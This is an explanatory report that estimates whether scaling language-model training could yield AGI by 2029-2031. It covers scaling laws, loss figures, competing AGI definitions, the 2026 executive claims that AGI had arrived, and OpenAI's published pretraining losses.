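# Estimating the probability that scaled language model training alone produces AGI within a few years

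## Language models, scaling and the forecasting question

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. For most of the years since 2020, developers improved them mainly by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them with more data and more computation. Some researchers expect scaling to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years, while others think the method lacks something essential that no amount of scaling will supply. Here, AGI means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work a well-educated adult can do, and "a few years" means three to five years from December 2026, which puts the deadline between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031.

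### How a language model works

Language models read and write tokens. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. Developers fix the list of possible tokens before training starts. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens, and its web-page dataset averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. After "the opposite of hot is", a good model puts most of the probability on "cold". To write, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. At 1.4 tokens per word, a 500-word answer takes about 700 runs.

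The model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic units with adjustable connections between them. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which are called weights or parameters. Nearly all leading models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens are (only the earlier ones, in a model that writes text), turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and blends information from those tokens in those proportions. When processing a pronoun, the network can therefore draw directly on a name forty words earlier.

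A transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once, whereas older recurrent networks processed them one after another. This suits chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger translation model in three and a half days on eight processors, using a fraction of the computation earlier systems had needed. That saving is a large part of why scaling became practical.

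### Pretraining, post-training and test-time compute

Developers can spend computation on a model at three points in its life.

Pretraining comes first and produces the basic predictor. The training program shows the model a stretch of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this billions of times. Nobody has to label the data, because the next token in the text is the correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-3, a landmark model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. The pretrained model imitates writers, including careless ones, so if a text looks like the work of someone who gets sums wrong, the best prediction is a wrong sum.

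Post-training adjusts the weights further to make the model better at tasks. Today it is mainly reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or software with tests. The model makes many attempts, the program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. This requires a model that already succeeds occasionally. *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this point as a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic. The believer argues that if a model gets a long proof right once in a hundred tries, training can reward that success and raise the rate to ten in a hundred, then to ninety. The sceptic answers that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining.

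Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a prompt, with its weights fixed. The model writes out intermediate reasoning, often at length, before giving its answer, and each extra token of reasoning requires another run of the network.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and test-time compute, whereas earlier ones came largely from bigger models and bigger pretraining runs. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, heavier reinforcement learning, longer computation at the time of use and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months. Anyone who says that "scaling" will or won't reach AGI should therefore say which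 of these sources of improvement they are counting.

### What a loss figure means

Researchers track pretraining with one number, the loss. They take text that the model has not trained on, look up the probability it gave to each token that actually occurred, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 17%. The negative natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.77, and their average, the loss, is about 0.9. Since e to the power −0.9 is 0.41, a loss of 0.9 means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 41% on geometric average (the nth root of the product of n probabilities). The ordinary average is higher, 49%, because the logarithm gives more weight to cases where the model assigned the true token a low probability. Some papers report perplexity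 instead, which is e raised to the loss. Here it is 2.46, roughly as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens. A model that gave equal probability to each of Kaplan and colleagues' 50,257 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

A small difference in loss can greatly change the probability a model assigns to a long passage. Reducing the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 raises the average per-token probability only from 41% to 45%, but the gains multiply across tokens, so the better model assigns a 100-token passage a probability about 22,000 times higher.

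The loss can't reach zero, since nobody could predict every word that another person will write. Its minimum is unknown. Kaplan and colleagues made a very rough guess of 1.7 for their web text. OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reported losses below 0.8, but these don't contradict that guess, because OpenAI measured them on its own computer code. Loss depends on the text and the list of tokens used, so figures from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Loss also doesn't fully measure capability. OpenAI notes that written-out reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.

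### Training compute and effective compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. That is about 300 times as much compute as GPT-3 used.

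Better methods also let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A laboratory that uses four times as much compute, with methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold.

The rate at which efficiency improves is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the historical doubling time for pretraining methods at 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a guess of tenfold a year when post-training and better data are included, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold.

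Part of this progress may be a product of scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older recurrent design to the transformer, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so this is a long extrapolation. If it holds, forecasters can't assume that efficiency would keep improving at the old rate once growth in compute slowed.

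### How the idea that scale might suffice arose

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that the loss of transformer language models falls smoothly and predictably as model size, data and compute grow together. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the network's shape, such as its depth or width, hardly mattered. This suggested that a laboratory could get better prediction by spending more money, without waiting for a new idea. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks that people care about.

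*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested the predicted scaling curve with GPT-3, a model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type, and found that the loss stayed close to the curve. The more striking result was that GPT-3 could perform a task with no further training when the text it was given included worked examples, typically 10 to 100. It scored 86% on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, up from a previous best of 68%. But it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another, and it had trouble with questions like whether cheese melts in the fridge.

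Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling pure prediction was "likely to hit limits", and they suggested adding learning from human judgements, reinforcement learning and training on images. Developers later did all three. This history can support either side of the present argument, because the method did need additions but its inventors could already name them in 2020.

The independent writer Gwern Branwen (2020) offered a bolder reading in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. The essay's "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. Branwen contrasted this with a weaker view, attributed in the essay to DeepMind, that AGI will need both large computers and many separate inventions, one for each part of what a brain does.

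Branwen argues that training a model to predict text could lead to something like intelligence because of what the model must learn to keep improving. It first learns which letters are common, then spelling, then which words occur together, then grammar. Each stage is harder than the last and lowers the loss by less. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is the unit of loss when the logarithm is to base 2), yet a reader notices a wrong choice at once. Once the model has learned the easy regularities, its remaining errors involve cause and effect, who knows what, or where an argument is heading. To remove those errors, it would have to do something that amounts to understanding.

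Branwen called this argument logically impeccable but never found it convincing by itself, because the training might have required more text than exists or far more computing power than anyone could build. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. Branwen's essay reports that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, but it appears to compare a figure in bits with one in natural-log units. If so, the loss fell by only about a quarter, and a smaller improvement in prediction brought the new abilities, which if anything strengthens Branwen's case.

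### The argument and its three premises

A year later, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, set out the enthusiasts' case in numbered steps and was willing to grant most of it: that loss would keep falling, that it might reach its lowest possible value, and that a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of human abilities. But nost rejected the step about speed, because what scaling could eventually do does not establish how soon it would do it. The abilities that matter might depend on the very last reductions in loss, so that reaching them would take a hundred further tenfold increases in computation instead of one.

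With the dates put in, and with today's post-training included, the case for AGI within a few years rests on three premises:

1. Developers can go on enlarging training for a few more years, and the loss will keep falling as they do.
2. Lower loss and more training bring general ability, and bring it fast enough to matter within that time.
3. No ability that AGI requires lies beyond the reach of the method.

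Someone can accept any two of these and reject the other. Nost objects to the second. A person who thinks the world will run short of text or electricity doubts the first. Someone might reject the third because they expect models to keep improving at everything they already do without ever gaining certain other abilities, such as learning a new job over months the way an employee does.

The probability that scaling alone will produce AGI by 2031 is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the decade to count how often AGI arrives. A forecaster who says 30% is reporting how confident the evidence makes them. Patel ended the 2023 debate by giving a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach AGI by 2040, and a 30% probability that the sceptic was right. His forecast covered a far longer period than the one considered here.

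Since the argument needs all three premises, its probability can't exceed that of the weakest one. The exact rule is

P(all three) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2)

With illustrative values of 90%, 70% and 50%, the product is about 32%. The word "given" matters because the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, a model that suddenly managed something critics had thought impossible would be evidence for both the second and the third. Somebody who judges each premise in isolation and multiplies the results will probably get too low a probability. The product is also only the chance that this particular route works. AGI could arrive in the same years through a new method, so the probability of AGI by 2031 is at least as high as the probability that scaling alone gets there.

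## What counts as AGI and what counts as scaling alone

Both probabilities depend on what a forecaster counts as AGI, and the one for scaling alone also depends on what counts as scaling. Neither term has a settled meaning. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, coined "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in the early 2000s. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* (Kahn, 2026), Legg and his collaborators wanted a name for systems that could take on many kinds of problem, rather than programs that did one thing. That definition was precise enough to name a research field, but not to determine whether a forecast of AGI has come true.

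### Matching a well-educated adult

This report uses a definition close to the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper splits cognition into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists built from decades of human test results. The ten are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about unfamiliar problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57, with both getting zero for storing long-term memories.

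The total score can mislead, because a system could score 90 and still be unable to remember yesterday's work, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. A system with that memory gap wouldn't be AGI in the sense used here either, since much ordinary office work depends on what the worker learned last month.

It also matters which adults the AI is compared with. Hendrycks and colleagues require mastery of everything tested for a score of 100, which is more than a college degree implies. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a lower bar in March 2026. As Kahn describes it, an AI would have to reach the median of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on each of ten mental faculties. A model could pass DeepMind's test years before it scored 100 on the test from Hendrycks and colleagues.

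*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is too narrow a target because it is not very general, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead. That is a reasonable objection to the word "general", but it matters less to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do what people do.

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, took a more concrete route. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On 30 December 2024 they published a bet on ten tasks. They rated four as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the best humans can do. Going by the order of their list, the groups are:

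- **Ordinary adult:** follow a new film and explain its characters and plot twist; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
- **Expert:** write persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
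- **Best humans:** write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins the bet if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task. The AI may be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. He staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

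Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, presents this list as making the well-educated-adult standard concrete, but the list fits that standard poorly. Brundage would lose the bet if an AI did all six of the ordinary and expert tasks and nothing else, because he needs at least two tasks from the group that hardly any well-educated adult could do. In another respect the list is easier than the definition, since no task on it requires learning a job over several months.

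### Economic value, and every task

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, AGI depends on what work a system can take over rather than what it knows. "Most" could mean most hours worked or most wages paid, and physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out, accounts for a large part of both. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the economic value of work depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. On that view, the threshold could move without any change in the AI.

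The strictest definitions require AI to beat humans at everything. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites an older expert survey in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the survey's date was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two events seem unlikely to be 69 years apart, and much of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. Hendrycks and colleagues call AI at this level "Replacement AI" and treat it as a separate milestone from AGI.

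Aguilera Briones also used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge one claim under several families of definition: that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a full psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so this is more a worked example than a measurement, but it shows how people can agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

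### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where volunteers forecast events under written rules. Its main AGI question concerns "the first general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, gives the criteria in full. A single system must do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to unmask the machine;
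- control a robot that assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people;
- average at least 90% on a broad set of exam-style questions, with no subject below 75%;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The system must be integrated enough to, for instance, explain its exam answers or describe its progress while building the car, so a bundle of four specialised programs doesn't qualify. The question resolves when someone demonstrates a system with all four abilities, when the developers credibly state that an existing system has them, or when a committee of the question's author and two AI experts votes that it does.

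The robotics criterion makes the biggest difference. An AI that could do every desk job but couldn't assemble the car would not qualify, although it would clearly be AGI in the sense used here. Conversely, a system could meet all four criteria and still be unable to hold down a job for a year.

Metaculus also has an easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020). At the end of October 2025, its forecasters' estimate was October 2027, well before the window of 2029 to 2031, while the estimate for the general system was June 2033, after the window. Whether Metaculus forecasters expected AGI within a few years therefore depended on the criteria used.

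### The declarations of 2026

Several technology executives have said that AGI already exists. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to consider a definition Fridman called perhaps ridiculous, an AI that can start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* records his reply: "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." Huang reasoned that a simple app that went viral and then folded would qualify, because Fridman hadn't said how long the company must last. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. He was therefore claiming only that an AI could produce one lucky product, which is less than most people would expect from AGI.

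The next declarations came in September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He presented this as his personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing.

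Three days later Huang posted "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. He plainly did, though that doesn't make the claim false. The bigger problem is that he gave no criterion this time, so the claim can't be checked. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and also said it was "sort of" here.

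Those who replied to the executives disagreed with them for different reasons. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was very confident that an eight-year-old could do some trivial things that Astra couldn't. Walsh was holding Astra to a standard, whereas Johnson rejected the claim because she thinks no stable standard exists. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle test Brockman had cited, said that Astra had made meaningful progress but that the foundation was not claiming it was AGI.

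Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that by the well-educated-adult standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This is weak evidence about Astra, because it was one errand and Brockman named computer use as Astra's headline improvement. But it does show a gap in many tests, since GPT-5.6 would pass a test that records only whether the playlists moved, even though it falls short of an adult who could be left alone with the job.

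### Two readings of "scaling alone"

On the narrow reading, scaling alone means only larger pretraining runs of transformer language models. Critics often use this reading. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus says that his essay on deep learning hitting a wall was about the limits of "pure scaling". Scaling in this narrow sense is unlikely to be tested on its own, because the leading developers post-train their models before releasing them.

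The broad reading covers the same kind of model with more pretraining, more post-training, more test-time compute and ordinary engineering improvements. This is much closer to what developers do, but "ordinary" can describe any change that works. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says that whether memory sits in the weights, and whether the system is a transformer "or something else", are details. That attitude is sensible for someone building a product, but it would make a forecast about scaling empty, because any route to AGI would confirm it.

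One workable rule is to count an improvement as part of scaling if developers already know how to make it and the core of the system is still a transformer trained on prediction. If someone first had to discover a new way for machines to learn, scaling alone was not enough. Four cases are hard to classify under this rule.

**A much better model on nearly the same pretraining.** Suppose a developer improves only the post-training of an existing pretrained model, and the result is far more capable. On the narrow reading, scaling contributed nothing to the improvement, while on the broad reading the improvement counts as scaling. Dividing the credit between pretraining and post-training is hard because they can multiply each other's effects. For example, post-training might raise a small model's success rate from 10% to 15% and a large model's from 20% to 60%. Most of the large model's final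 score appears only after post-training, yet the same post-training did little for the small model. A researcher needs all four numbers to separate the causes, and outsiders rarely have them. When Stratechery asked whether Astra had a new pretraining run, Brockman declined to discuss the model's internal details beyond saying that OpenAI had trained it on more than 100,000 processors.

**A model that relies on code interpreters and verifiers.** A code interpreter runs programs the model writes. A verifier is software that checks an answer, for example by running tests on code or checking each step of a proof. Marcus argues that much of the progress in early 2026 on long software tasks probably came from such tools and the "harnesses" that connect models to them. He calls this a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

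Marcus is right that these tools are symbolic, but he doesn't measure how much they contributed. One could do so by giving an older model the same tools and seeing how much of the gap closed. The broad reading already includes verifiers, since post-training consists largely of having a program score the model's attempts. Marcus and a believer in broad scaling could therefore watch the same model succeed and both claim to have been right. They differ over what comes next. Marcus expects these techniques to work best in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. If he is right, the gains won't spread to the rest of a well-educated adult's work.

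Developers can give a transformer something like memory by letting it take in much longer texts at once, or by having it write notes to a file and read them later. Both are ordinary engineering, and Brockman says note-taking has gone "unreasonably far". Hendrycks and colleagues regard long texts and search tools as workarounds that hide a missing ability. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience.

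Whether such a module counts as scaling alone depends on what it takes to build. If a developer could build it by running familiar training every night on the day's records, it would count under the broad reading. If it worked only after someone had found a new way for a network to absorb new experience without damaging what it already knew, scaling alone would not have been enough, even if the system still had a transformer at its centre.

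Suppose a scaled-up language model designs a new kind of learning system in 2029, and that system becomes the first AGI. Scaling produced the inventor, but the AGI itself is not a scaled language model. No public example comes close to this. Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, but that is much less than inventing the training method. It is best to count this case as a failure of both readings and estimate its probability separately, because it depends on whether AI can do original research.

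The table gives the verdict on each reading if AGI arrived by the route in the left-hand column.

| How AGI arrives | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining only | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Better post-training on nearly the same pretraining | Refuted | Confirmed |
| A model with code interpreters and verifiers | Refuted | Confirmed, though Marcus would credit symbolic methods |
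| A transformer with added memory | Refuted | Confirmed if the memory uses known methods, refuted if it needed a new one |
| A training method that an AI invented | Refuted | Refuted, though scaling produced the inventor |

These choices can change a forecast more than years of new evidence would. A forecaster might give a 2% probability to AGI by 2031 from larger pretraining only, a further 18% to the other routes that fit the broad reading, 7% to a method that an AI invents and 5% to one that humans invent. These numbers are made up, but the pattern is realistic. The forecaster could truthfully put the probability for scaling alone at 2% on the narrow reading, 20% on the broad one, or 27% if scaling also gets credit for what its models invent. The probability of AGI by any route is 32%.

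### Why "a few years" needs a date

A prediction that AGI is a few years away can be repeated every year without ever being wrong. Even with a fixed starting point, the probability differs considerably depending on whether "a few years" means three or five. If AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each year from December 2026, the probability would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, by the end of 2029 and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, by the end of 2031.

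The forecaster also has to say what must happen by the deadline. The Metaculus rules use the date when someone first publicly describes the system, even if the verdict comes later. A model that a company finished in 2029 and kept secret until 2032 would count as 2032. Marcus and Brundage ask whether the tasks are technically feasible by the end of 2027. A task could therefore count as passed even if nobody had tried it on an AI by then, and the judges may take months after the deadline to decide.

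## Whether prediction keeps improving as training grows

The argument's first premise is that the loss will keep falling as developers enlarge training. This looked doubtful in late 2024, because several very large training runs had reportedly disappointed the companies behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their models' losses up to November 2026, and both sets show new lows. It is less clear how much of the fall came from bigger training runs, and therefore what will happen to the loss when spending on computers can no longer grow as fast.

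### What ten times more compute buys

Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020 that loss falls smoothly with scale. Two years later a DeepMind team produced a formula that shows how to divide a budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted their losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

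L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain if the model and its training text were both infinitely large. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from having too little text. The exponents a and b determine how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow. Because the two terms are added, enlarging the model but not the text soon reduces the loss very little.

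In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the data from a graph in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so one can calculate which N and D give the lowest loss for any amount of compute. With the corrected constants, loss is lowest when N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. The loss above the floor is then proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.178. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^−0.178, or 0.66, which removes about a third of what remains.

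| Training compute (FLOP) | Best number of parameters | Best number of tokens | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²³ | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10²⁵ | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

A tenfold increase in compute that lowers the loss by 0.053 per token makes a 100-token passage about 190 times more probable, even though the total loss barely seems to change. The next tenfold increase makes the passage only about 33 times more probable. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 49 times as much compute.

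These constants describe models of up to about 16 billion parameters that DeepMind trained on its own collection of text, so they can't be used to predict the loss of a 2026 model trained on other data. But the shape of the curve may still apply. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. If a loss curve gets steeper instead, effective compute has begun to grow faster, a delayed improvement has arrived all at once, or the measurement has changed.

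### GPT-4.5 and the flat years

Bloomberg and The Information reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all been disappointed by recent large training runs, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*. OpenAI's new model, Orion, reportedly improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Anthropic had trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but hadn't released it.

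The research firm SemiAnalysis rejected the pessimistic interpretation, writing that Claude 3.5 Opus had scaled as it should and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for a smaller model. Understanding AI replied that both accounts could be true. If either company had a dramatically better model, it would have sold access at a high price, as OpenAI had just done with a $200-a-month subscription for its best reasoning model.

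OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Many people found it disappointing, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the site he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

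The losses that OpenAI has now published settle part of that dispute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, puts GPT-4o's loss at 0.904 and GPT-4.5's at 0.876, so the bigger run did produce a better predictor.

GPT-4.5 improved less than the historical formula would predict. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said at its release that it had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI expects future models to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70 on its test text. If that is right, the floor is at most 0.68, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, was at least 0.23 above it. Removing a third of that gap, as the formula predicts for ten times the compute, would have brought the loss down to 0.83 or lower. This is only a rough check because the exponent comes from different text and much smaller models, but it agrees with SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments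 and RL for Science*, which mentions pretraining problems at OpenAI that the company has since fixed.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi, that apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining but before any post-training) hardly improved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Most of this flat period reflects reuse of the same base model rather than failed attempts to improve it. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains came from post-training. When a company keeps the same base model, its pretraining loss stays the same, whether or not scaling could have lowered it.

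OpenAI also had practical reasons to wait. Continuing the old trend would have taken a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which You estimates would have needed at least 200,000 processors. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 but needed many of them to serve its users and run experiments. Transformer concludes that the run would probably have taken up around half of OpenAI's processors for three months. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. The flat years are therefore weak evidence that larger pretraining had stopped working, since OpenAI seldom tried it. GPT-4.5 is better evidence, and it points to a smaller return than expected.

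### The steep fall of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. Every model predicted the same text, a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table lists some of the losses in order of model release.

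| Base model | Loss on OpenAI's code |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 0.761 |
| Unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.732 |

Pachocki linked several of these losses to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use written-out reasoning well. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results.

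METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured the change in pace in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by plotting the losses against the models' release dates and fitting two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The earlier line falls by 0.022 a year and the later one by 0.156 a year, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model, which would have made the recent fall steeper.

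Such a fit is sensitive to the method used, because OpenAI published only 13 data points and fewer than ten months lie after the break. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that METR's range is four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

The ratio is also high partly because the loss fell so slowly in the flat years. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, an average of 0.057 a year. The 2026 pace is a little under three times that average. If OpenAI postponed improvements that it could have made in 2024 and 2025, some of the 2026 fall is catching up, and the loss won't keep falling at the same rate once those improvements have been made.

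OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-running research and investments in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI systems that helped with the work. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, a released model would reach 0.68 to 0.70 around April or May 2027. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at that level, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

### How far to trust the curve

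Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text.

Random noise is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the loss has dropped by 0.14 since GPT-4o and every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses together. A more serious problem is that one company's code may not be representative of text in general. If OpenAI added more code to its training data in 2026, or code more like its own, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on history books, for example. OpenAI warns that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models were trained on.

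Microsoft partly checked this result by running its own base model, MAI-2, on the same test text with OpenAI's permission. It used the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. thezvi quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, as reporting a loss of 0.819, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company can therefore get well below GPT-4.5's loss on this code, which makes it less likely that a peculiarity of OpenAI's training data explains the whole fall. The check would be stronger if Microsoft weren't such a close partner of OpenAI.

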